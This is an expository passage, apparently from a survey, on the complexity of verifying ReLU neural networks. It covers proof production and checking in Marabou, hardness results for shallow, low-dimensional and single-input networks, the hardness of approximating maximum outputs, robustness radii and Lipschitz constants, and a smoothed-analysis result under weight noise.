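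One test of proof production ran Marabou on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 questions, and the proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The paper reports that checking the proofs was 66.5% faster on average than the original search.

The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 proofs. A slower but more precise solver then showed, in under 20 seconds per leaf, that all 77 cases were contradictory. So the verdicts were right, but some of the proofs were faulty, probably because of rounding. A user who saw only the verdicts would not have known about the faulty proofs.

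Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% overhead doesn't include any time lost by doing without them. A preprocessing step also ran before the proof began, so the proofs don't cover it. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still lists proof production as compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

Memory was a bigger problem than time. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the proof-producing Marabou on the same 180 ACAS Xu questions in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. With 16 GB of memory, Marabou ran out on 57 of them. The average proof had about 302,000 vectors across the safe ACAS Xu instances that every version in their comparison solved, and each vector has an entry for every equation in the problem. By comparison, the network has only about 13,300 weights and biases.

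Many of these vectors justify lemmas that the final contradictions never use. The 2025 method starts from a leaf and traces which lemmas its contradiction depends on. It then looks for lemmas that the leaf can do without. In one worked example, the multipliers yield 0 ≤ −2. Without a certain lemma they yield 0 ≤ −1, which is still a contradiction, so the program can drop the lemma. The averages for three of the six benchmarks, before and after shrinking with the paper's preferred method, are:

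| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Checking time | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 288 s |
| CORA (images of digits) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s | 1,278 s → 1,406 s |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | 61 s → 60 s |

Before they were shrunk, the CORA proofs took longer to check than to find. Checking is simpler than searching, but a checker still has to go through the whole proof. On ACAS Xu, a version that only traces dependencies never ran out of memory and raised the number of instances proved safe from 82 to 107.

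Shrinking removes unneeded lemmas, but it doesn't reduce the number of leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Proofs can also help a verifier avoid splits. The multipliers at a leaf indicate which earlier splits caused the contradiction, so the verifier can skip other cases that contain the same combination. *PICID* (2025) develops this idea, which SAT solvers have used for decades.

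### Checking the checker

With a proof, the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and the checker is a much smaller program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs, written in the theorem prover Imandra. It also gives a machine-checked proof of the checker's central step, which is that if the multipliers pass the test, the corresponding question about the network has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, so that a checker can confirm an untrusted solver's results without rounding.

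Proofs about neural networks are not yet connected to proofs about the larger systems that contain them. To prove that an aircraft or a robot behaves safely, engineers have to combine the network's verified property with a model of the physical world, which they can do in a general theorem prover like Isabelle. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) lists importing a network verifier's proof into such a proof as future work.

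### What a regulator can check

A regulator with access to the weights can confirm a reported failure by running the network once. If the developer claims the network is safe but supplies no proof, the regulator has to repeat the search or trust the developer's verifier. For the ACAS Xu instances in the table, checking a shrunken proof took 8 seconds on average, while verification took nearly five minutes. Even with a proof, the regulator would have to make sure it applies to the software in use, because verifiers analyze an idealized mathematical version of the network.

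Few developers could supply such a proof today. In 2025 Isac and colleagues counted only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce proofs. Their own method did not yet cover abstract interpretation, a family of fast bounding techniques that many verifiers rely on. A missing proof is also hard to interpret, since the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe but its shortest proof too long to write down.

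## Do small or shallow networks escape the hardness?

The NP-hardness proof turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and 2n + m ReLU neurons. Larger formulas therefore need larger networks, so restricting a network's size might make it easier to verify. Limiting the number of ReLU neurons does make verification easier, but limiting only the depth or only the number of inputs does not.

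### One hidden layer

The network s used to prove the safety problem coNP-hard has a single hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange's 2021 proof uses a similar network of the same size, whose output reaches n/2 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A ReLU network needs at least one hidden layer, so limiting depth alone does not remove the hardness.

They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard if each ReLU neuron reads only one input, because the output condition can combine the neurons' outputs. It also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Rounding the weights to −1, 0 and 1, which some developers do to compress a network, therefore doesn't make the worst case easy.

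### Hardness without an input box

These constructions use the corners of a box to represent truth assignments, so the hardness might come from restricting inputs to the box. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove this restriction and ask whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases has a positive output for some real input.

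Their proof starts from a graph whose edges carry whole-number weights, some of them negative. Divide the nodes into two groups and add up the weights of the edges that run between the groups. Deciding whether some division gives a positive total is NP-complete. The corresponding network has one input per node and two ReLU neurons per edge:

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with |xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ).

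If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, each edge between the groups contributes its weight and all other edges contribute 0. For example, in a graph with three nodes, let edge 1–2 have weight 3 and edges 1–3 and 2–3 have weight −2 each. Separating node 1 from the others gives f(1, 0, 0) = 3 − 2 = 1.

This time fractional inputs need no extra gadget. Take x = (0.9, 0.4, 0) and let a threshold rise from 0 to 0.9, dividing the nodes into those above it and those below. Up to 0.4, nodes 1 and 2 are above the threshold, and the total for that division is −4. From 0.4 to 0.9, only node 1 is above it, and the total is 1. Weighting the totals by the lengths of the two ranges gives 0.4 · (−4) + 0.5 · 1 = −1.1, which is f(x). The same calculation works for every input, because |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the range of thresholds that separate nodes i and j. So f(x) can be positive only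 if some division has a positive total.

In a ReLU network without biases, halving the input halves the output, so we can scale any violation down until it is as close to 0 as we like. Suitable biases then shift the function so that the violation is close to any other chosen point instead. The safety problem is therefore coNP-hard for every fixed input set that contains a ball, however small. Shrinking the box around an image usually helps because many neurons become stable, but in these networks every neuron switches at the center of the box and so stays unstable.

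### Zonotopes

The same question has a geometric form. The zonotope generated by vectors a₁, …, aₙ is the set of all points λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ with every λᵢ between 0 and 1. Two vectors in the plane generate a parallelogram. For a given x, the largest value of y·x over all points y in the zonotope is

ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

because the best choice is λᵢ = 1 when aᵢ·x is positive and λᵢ = 0 otherwise.

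A bias-free network with one hidden layer is a difference of two such sums, once we rescale its output weights to 1 or −1. The neurons with weight 1 generate a zonotope Z⁺ and those with weight −1 generate Z⁻. The output is never positive exactly when Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the maximum over Z⁺ can't exceed the maximum over Z⁻. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing toward that point's side, gives a positive output.

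For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), Z⁺ is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and Z⁻ is the unit square. The diagonal lies inside the square, so the output is never positive. If all three signs were reversed, the square would have to lie inside the diagonal for the output never to be positive. The square's corner (1, 0) is not on the diagonal, and the input (1, −1) gives the output 1.

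Zonotope containment comes up in robotics and control. Kulmburg and Althoff had already shown in 2021 that it is coNP-hard. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that this implies the hardness of the network question, but they consider their own graph proof more direct.

### Few inputs

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. With d inputs, n hyperplanes create at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d, this grows like nᵈ. Inside each region, the weighted sums of the second layer are linear functions of the input, so they cut the region with another n hyperplanes. Later layers divide the resulting regions in the same way.

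A verifier can list all the regions and solve a linear program for each output limit in each one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this takes n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the instance, for h hidden layers of n neurons. If h and d are both fixed, the running time is polynomial, but it can still be hopeless. For n = 1,000:

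| Inputs d | Hidden layers h | Regions, at most | Time at a million regions per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 166,667,501 | under 3 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 880 years |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | about 10²⁸ years |

The simpler estimate nᵈ gives 10⁹ regions for three inputs and 10⁶⁰ for 20.

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but its six hidden layers of 50 neurons each allow up to 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions by the same count. Reluplex settled most of these networks with far fewer case splits, so such a limit can be far above the number of cases a verifier has to check.

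### Fixed-parameter tractability

The bound n^(hd) is a problem because d is in the exponent of n. An algorithm that took 2ᵈ · n³ steps would also be exponential in d, but for n = 1,000 and d = 20 it would need about 10¹⁵ steps instead of 10⁶⁰. Parameterized complexity studies this difference. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter d if some algorithm solves it in g(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the input, c is a constant and g is any function of d alone. The number k of ReLU neurons is one such parameter, because solving 2ᵏ linear programs is always enough.

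Until recently, it was an open question whether the input dimension is also such a parameter. The evidence that it isn't comes from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph with n nodes has k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every set of k nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that takes g(k) · nᶜ steps.

Theorists sort problems like this into the W-hierarchy, a chain of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. The class W[t] is based on the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit's output can be made true by setting exactly k of its inputs to true. The circuit has bounded depth, and any path from an input to the output passes through at most t gates with more than two inputs. The clique problem is among the hardest in W[1]. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem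 in W[1], which most theorists think is impossible.

A more precise assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. It implies both that P ≠ NP and that no algorithm finds cliques in g(k) · n^(o(k)) steps.

The hypothesis also gives a stronger lower bound on the running time of complete verifiers than P ≠ NP does. The network for a formula has 2n + m ReLU neurons, and a standard lemma lets us assume that m is proportional to n. So under the hypothesis, the worst-case time grows exponentially in the number of ReLU neurons.

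### Finding cliques with a few inputs

The reduction from 3-SAT needs one input per variable, so it can't show that verification is hard for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues (2026) give a reduction that needs only k inputs to search for a clique of k nodes. It uses an equally hard version of the problem, in which each node has one of k colors and the clique must contain one node of each color.

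Every node gets a whole number, and each of the k inputs picks a node of one color by taking that node's number as its value. The hidden layer builds narrow spikes of height 1 from three neurons each, like the spike between the test points in the absolute-value example. Some spikes sit where an input equals the number of a node of the right color. Others sit where the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two nodes joined by an edge. The network adds up all the spikes.

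For this to work, each sum has to identify a single edge. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, the sum 5 could come from 1 + 4 or 2 + 3. The reduction therefore takes its numbers from a Sidon set, in which every pair of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. Let 1 and 2 be red, 4 and 8 green, and 13 and 21 blue. If edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13 and 4 to 13, the input (1, 4, 13) hits three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. If the graph had no such triangle, the output would never exceed 5.

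With one hidden layer, the violation problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would find cliques faster than is believed possible. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves it in g(d) · N^(o(d)) steps. The same holds for zonotope containment because of its link to this problem. Each hidden neuron in the construction has only a few nonzero weights, all fairly small, so the worst case is no easier for sparse networks with small weights.

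Froese and colleagues conclude that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal, though their result allows improvements by a constant factor in the exponent. An algorithm that took n^(d/2) steps would reduce 10⁶⁰ steps to 10³⁰ in the example with 20 inputs. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

With h hidden layers, the problem is W[h]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension k. In the proof, the first layer turns the k input numbers into a list of which k variables are true, and each later layer evaluates one level of "and" or "or" in a formula. Nobody knows whether the problem is in W[h] or is harder.

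### One input and many layers

A network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons has a graph with at most n + 1 straight pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. For example, a layer with two neurons can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying this function 30 times in succession takes 60 neurons and produces 2³⁰ pieces, more than a billion.

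In their 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that single-input networks are NP-hard to verify if the depth is unlimited. The idea is to pack many choices into the digits of one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the input 472 means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. The first hidden layer has a steep ramp just below each of 100, 200, …, 900, and 472 has passed four of them, so the first digit is 4. The network subtracts 400, and the next layer uses ramps near 10, 20, …, 90 to read the 7 from 72. The remaining layers evaluate the formula. Each choice now costs a layer instead of an input. An input that isn't a whole number may produce meaningless digits, but this does no harm, because the part that evaluates the formula never has a positive output unless the formula has a satisfying choice. (This construction needs wide layers, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural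 Networks* lists finding a zero of a single-input network as NP-complete even with at most four neurons per hidden layer.)

Combining the two constructions shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can replace the exponent hd, the product of depth and dimension, with one proportional to their sum, h + d. With ten inputs and ten hidden layers, hd is 100 and h + d is 20.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the hardness of single-input networks also arises in additive models, which sum a separate function of each input feature and which many people consider easy to interpret. Suppose we fix some of the features and ask whether the prediction stays the same for all values of the others. Checking this universal property amounts to finding the smallest and largest value of each remaining function. If the functions are cubic splines,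 this takes polynomial time because the model lists all their pieces explicitly. If they are ReLU networks with continuous inputs, the question is coNP-complete. It becomes easy again if each feature can take only a fixed number of values, because one can try the values feature by feature.

### Questions that stay easy

Some questions have fast algorithms even for networks with many neurons. For one hidden layer, we can decide in polynomial time whether the output is 0 for every input, or whether the function is convex. The function bends only along its neurons' hyperplanes, so it is enough to group the neurons that share a hyperplane and add up their bends. In

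f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ½ · ReLU(2 − 2x),

both neurons switch at x = 1. One increases the slope by 1 there and the other decreases it by 1, so the bend disappears and f(x) = x − 1 everywhere.

For networks with one hidden layer, "f(x) = 0 for all x" is therefore easy to check, although "f(x) ≤ 0 for all x" is coNP-complete. With a second hidden layer, the first check becomes hard too. We can lower the output of a clique network so that it is positive only when there is a clique. Passing this output through one more ReLU then gives the zero function exactly when there is no clique.

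Another example is injectivity, which means that different inputs always produce different outputs. Developers need it to run a network backwards. Deciding whether a single layer of ReLU neurons is injective is coNP-complete, but Froese and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial.

The layer fails to be injective if, in some region, the weight vectors of the active neurons don't span the whole input space. We can then move the input a little without changing any neuron's output. To find such a region, the algorithm repeatedly picks at most d + 1 neurons, where d is the number of inputs, at least one of which must be active, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds an independent direction, so the algorithm makes at most d choices. For three inputs, this gives at most 64 combinations, however many neurons the layer has. The algorithm is therefore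 fixed-parameter tractable, but it is impractical for 20 inputs, where the limit is about 3 × 10²⁶. With two hidden layers, even fixed-parameter tractability is unlikely, because Froese and colleagues showed in 2026 that the problem becomes as hard as finding cliques.

Input-convex networks have no negative weights after the first layer, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Proving a lower limit on the output then takes one linear program. We replace each ReLU, v = max(0, z), by the inequalities v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, and minimizing the output pushes every v down to its true value. Proving an upper limit is still hard. If every edge weight in the graph network above is 1, the network is input-convex, and its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two, which is NP-hard to compute.

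Another problem is to compute the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If we measure the input change by adding up the changes in all inputs, 2d linear programs are enough for an input-convex network with d inputs. If we measure it by the largest change in any one input, as the usual robustness box does, the known method needs 2ᵈ. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 1,568 linear programs in the first case and a 237-digit number in the second. For ordinary straight-line distance, several groups showed in 2026 that the problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, even for input-convex networks with one hidden layer.

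### Networks in use

Few networks in use are small enough for these algorithms. A controller with four inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most 251,176 regions, so a verifier could check them all. ACAS Xu is also a small controller, but its depth makes full enumeration infeasible. Image classifiers have far more inputs, from hundreds to many thousands.

We can sometimes reduce the input dimension by choosing a narrower property. Suppose we only want to know whether an image classifier tolerates changes in brightness and contrast. The allowed images have the form a·x⁰ + b, where x⁰ is the original image and a and b are numbers. We can fold this formula into the first layer, which leaves a network with two inputs, however many pixels the image has. But this property is much weaker than robustness on a full box, and the number of layers still appears in the exponent.

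Limiting the number of unstable neurons is the restriction that fits large networks best. A classifier may have thousands of ReLU neurons, but if only 20 are unstable on a small box around an image, a verifier can decide whether the network is safe on that box by solving about a million linear programs. The number isn't guaranteed to be this low. Froese and colleagues say it isn't clear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy them. For a particular network and box, though, a verifier can quickly compute an upper limit on the number of unstable neurons by bound tightening before it begins the search.

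## Is an approximate answer easier to get?

The hardness results described so far concern exact answers. Relaxing the requirements makes some hard problems easier, but none of the relaxations below makes ReLU networks easy to verify in the worst case. One is to accept an estimate of the network's maximum output that is, for example, at most 10% too high. Another is to let the verifier give either answer when the output comes very close to its limit. A third is to add a little random noise to the network's weights, which might help if the hard networks are very finely tuned.

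### Estimating the maximum output

An approximation algorithm with factor 2 returns a number that is at least the true maximum and at most twice as large. For some networks this is much easier than finding the maximum itself. In the input-convex graph network, the maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when we split the graph's nodes in two, which is NP-hard to compute. But we can simply report the total number of edges, which is never less than the maximum. It is also at most twice the maximum, because if we place the nodes one at a time, each in the group that has fewer of its neighbors so far, at least half of all edges run between the groups.

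This fails if edges can have negative weights. The network then outputs 0 whenever all inputs are equal, so its maximum over the box is either 0 or positive, and Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that telling these two cases apart is NP-complete. An estimate within any fixed factor of the maximum must be 0 if the maximum is 0 and positive if the maximum is positive. An algorithm that produces such an estimate would therefore solve an NP-complete problem, even if the factor were a million. In 2026 Froese and colleagues extended this to networks with few inputs. Approximating the maximum within any factor is W[1]-hard in the input dimension for one hidden layer, and it is NP-hard for a single input if the depth is unlimited.

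Bounding the absolute error instead of the ratio doesn't make the problem easier either. Absolute error may be a better measure, since adding 100 to the output turns a choice between 0 and 1 into a choice between 100 and 101, which changes the ratio but not the difference. But the edge weights are whole numbers, so a positive maximum is at least 1, and an estimate with an error below ½ is enough to tell it from 0. If we multiply the output weights by 1,000, a positive maximum is at least 1,000, so even an error of 499 is small enough.

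### The distance to the nearest counterexample

For robustness, the most useful number is the radius, the size of the smallest change to a given input that produces a counterexample. A certifier guaranteed to be accurate to within a factor α would return a number r such that the true radius lies between r and αr.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied this problem with the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem doesn't fix a factor for any particular network size. The result applies to both lower and upper bounds, because multiplying a lower bound by the approximation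 factor gives an upper bound of the same quality. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also ruled out algorithms that take 2^(o(nᶜ)) steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. For example, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} cover 1, 2 and 3. A simple greedy method comes within a factor of about ln n of the best cover for n elements, and guaranteeing a noticeably smaller factor is NP-hard.

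The link to networks is easiest to see if inputs can only be 0 or 1. The network has one input per set, with 1 meaning "chosen", and its output is positive only if the chosen sets cover everything. Starting from the all-zero input, the smallest ℓ₁ change that makes the output positive is then the size of the smallest cover. If fractions are allowed, setting all three inputs in the example to ½ gives every element a total of 1 with an ℓ₁ change of only 1.5, so a network with real inputs must be built to prevent such partial choices. Weng and colleagues prove the 0/1 case first and then the case of real inputs.

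The logarithmic factor understates how hard the problem is. Let f be the graph network with positive and negative edge weights, and add one more input t:

F(x, t) = f(x) − 0.001 + 2·ReLU(t − ½).

All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a positive output counts as bad. At the all-zero input, the output is −0.001. Raising t to just above 0.5005 always gives a counterexample. If some division of the nodes has a positive total, there is a counterexample much closer to the all-zero input, because raising the inputs of one group to 0.002 makes f at least 0.002. If no division does, f is never positive, so only raising t can make the output positive.

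So the largest change needed in any one input is either at most 0.002 or about 0.5, and an algorithm that estimated it within a factor of 200 would solve an NP-complete problem. Replacing 0.001 with 0.0001 makes the factor ten times larger and requires only one more digit. The same argument works for the ℓ₁ norm, where the distance to the closer counterexample grows by at most a factor equal to the number of nodes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the radius within any fixed factor, even when the network has only one hidden layer and a counterexample farther away is already known.

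### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant offers another way to bound the radius. If the correct class leads by 2 points and the lead can change by at most 10 points per unit of input change, no change smaller than 0.2 alters the classification.

Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for one hidden layer and ordinary straight-line distance. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis showed that for two hidden layers and two other common measures of distance, even approximating the constant to within a factor of almost N is NP-hard, where N is the length of the network's description.

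We can use the graph network to show that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is hard. Passing its output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers. If the original output is never positive, the new network is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so an approximation within any factor would distinguish the two cases. Froese and colleagues used the same step in 2026 to show that approximation within any factor is also W[1]-hard in the input dimension.

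With one hidden layer this argument fails, because checking for the zero function is easy there, so Froese and colleagues adapt their clique network instead. A clique of k nodes has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and T is the number of nodes plus the number of edges. They show that the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't. For three nodes, these bounds are 288 and 280. For ten nodes, they are 24,200 and 24,192, so an estimate with an error of 1% isn't accurate enough to determine whether the clique exists. The proof shows that computing the exact value is hard, but not that estimating it is.

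For input-convex networks with one hidden layer, an estimate is easier to get in one respect. With straight-line distance, computing the exact constant is W[1]-hard, but a randomized algorithm that Shenmaier published in 2018 gets within a fraction ε of it. For d inputs, the algorithm takes (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial. For an error of 10%, the first factor is 9,261 with three inputs and about 3 × 10²⁶ with 20, however many neurons the network has. Froese and colleagues describe another method, which replaces the neurons with a smaller set whose size depends only on d and ε and then checks every case for that set.

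### Leaving room for borderline cases

Limits on a network's output are often rough figures. If the limit is 100, it may not matter what a verifier answers when the maximum is between 99 and 101. The verifier then has to be right only if the network is clearly safe, with a maximum of at most 99, or clearly unsafe, with a maximum of at least 101. (For networks with smooth activation functions, such a tolerance can matter even more, because the exact problem may not be in NP.)

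In the reduction from 3-SAT, the single-output network s has a maximum output of m if a formula with m clauses is satisfiable, and at most m − 1 if it is not. A tolerance of just under ½ on either side of the limit m − ½ therefore makes the problem no easier. But with 1,000 clauses, the two maximums can be 1,000 and 999, and a tolerance of 1% would cover both.

Proving that it is hard to get an answer within some percentage of the true value requires formulas that are far from satisfiable. If every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables makes it false. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false.

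Most of this gap can disappear in the output of the network s. For example, a formula can contain 100 copies of each of the eight possible clauses on three variables. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false, so it satisfies 700 of the 800 clauses. But if every input is ½, s outputs 795.5, because all 800 clauses count as satisfied and the penalty for three fractional inputs is 4.5, however many clauses use them.

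Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a network that keeps the whole gap. It uses four ReLU neurons per clause. If the clause's three literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the clause contributes

⅔·[ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓).

The first three neurons reward literals that are close to 1. The fourth removes the excess if more than one literal is true. For the single clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃, this gives:

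| Input | First three neurons, weighted | Fourth neuron | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

A satisfied clause contributes ⅓ and a false one contributes 0. The input with ½ everywhere, on which the original OR gadget failed, now scores lower than either.

Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the network's maximum is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. To see why, let δⱼ be the distance from qⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1. A little algebra shows that the clause contributes

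⅓·[min(1, q₁ + q₂ + q₃) − δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃].

We round every input to 0 or 1, with ½ rounding up. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals were rounded down to 0, so qⱼ = δⱼ and the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding. Every other clause contributed at most ⅓. At least u clauses are false after rounding, so the total before rounding is at most (m − u)/3. The best assignment reaches this bound.

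For 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable. In Håstad's other case, at least 60 clauses fail under every assignment, so the maximum is at most 180. A limit of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on either side, and for m clauses the margin is m/60. Since the margin grows with the network, a tolerance of 5% doesn't make the worst case easier.

### Adding noise to the weights

The simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice but very slow on specially built examples. Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain this. An adversary chooses an instance, small random noise is added to every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. If only finely tuned instances are slow, the average is low. Verification might also be hard only on finely tuned instances, because the networks in the hardness proofs have very regular weights.

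Soltanalian tests this idea on the four-neuron construction. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Rounding the results gives the verifier exact numbers to work with. The input box and the output limit stay the same. (Randomized smoothing, despite its name, is a different idea, which adds noise to a classifier's inputs.)

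Changing one weight or bias shifts the output by at most twice the change, wherever the input lies in the box. Soltanalian adds up these effects and bounds the total shift by 23m times the typical change in a weight. For m = 600 clauses, the average shift is at most about 5.4, while the margin is 10. Both numbers are proportional to m, so their ratio is the same for larger networks. The bound on the shift is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so it rarely rises far above its average. The noisy network therefore has the same answer as the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which is above 0.9996 for 64 clauses.

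A fixed gap of 1 would not be enough, as one of the report's numerical checks illustrates. The check combines up to 128 blocks of eight clauses and measures the noise level at which the guarantee fails half the time. As the number of blocks grows, this level stays close to 0.0011 if every block contributes to the gap, but falls from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one block does.

Suppose some complete verifier had a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every network. We could then solve 3-SAT by building the network for a formula in one of Håstad's two cases, adding the noise ourselves and running the verifier for at most 100 times its average running time. This method could fail because the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time, or a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise, but the total probability of failure is below ⅓.

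Such a verifier would therefore put all of NP in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Most theorists think BPP does not contain all of NP, though this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If they are right, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every original network at this noise level, even when the networks are restricted to one hidden layer in which each neuron takes at most three inputs.

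Soltanalian notes that an adversary still chooses the original network, so the theorem doesn't predict running times for trained networks. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when the input dimension is fixed, few neurons are unstable, or training produces suitable margins. The noise is small compared with the weights, and larger noise could give a different result.

The result comes from a July 2026 technical report by a single author, who acknowledges using language models "substantially" to explore the proof and draft the text, so it deserves more caution than the older theorems. The formula for the maximum is easy to check by hand, as above, and the report also compares it with an independent solver on 18 random formulas. The noise argument uses standard tools, but other researchers should check its constants and rounding details. Soltanalian notes that other reductions with a large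 gap, including the one from graphs, could support a similar result.

### Cheap bounds without a guarantee

A program can still compute a correct lower bound on the radius quickly, because 0 is always one. These theorems show that it is hard to guarantee a bound close to the true radius on every network.

Weng and colleagues' method, Fast-Lin, computes a lower bound on the radius by replacing each unstable ReLU with linear limits. An attack, a program that searches for counterexamples, gives an upper bound, since the radius can't be larger than the distance to a known counterexample. For a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, Reluplex could also compute the exact radius. Measured by the largest change in any pixel, the exact radius averaged 0.0777. Fast-Lin certified 0.0309, too low by a factor of 2.5, while the attack's bound of 0.0806 was only 4% too high.

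For larger networks Reluplex was too slow, so only the two bounds are available. These are averages over 100 images, for changes that turn the correct class into a randomly chosen wrong one:

| Network | Certified radius | Distance found by attack | Ratio | Time to certify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer of 1,024 neurons | 0.0308 | 0.1291 | 4.2 | 0.16 s |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.1484 | 6.7 | 1.1 s |
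| Digits, 3 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.1303 | 16 | 2.3 s |
| Small color photos, 5 hidden layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 21 | 37 s |

The ratio limits how far off either bound can be, so if the bounds nearly meet for a particular image, both are close to the true value, even though no general guarantee exists. Here the bounds are far apart for the deeper networks. For an image with the average values in the last row, the certificate proves that the network is robust to changes of up to 0.0009 per pixel, and the attack shows that it is not robust if changes of 0.0187 or more are allowed. Together, these results don't determine whether the network meets a required tolerance of 0.005.

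## What happens with transformers, recurrence and richer properties?

The theorems so far concern a single pass through a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, and properties that limit its output. But a controller runs in a loop, a language model reads texts of different lengths, and the buyer of a trained network may want to know whether someone has hidden a trigger in it. These differences can push the problem beyond NP and coNP. Some make it undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs.

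### Running a network in a loop

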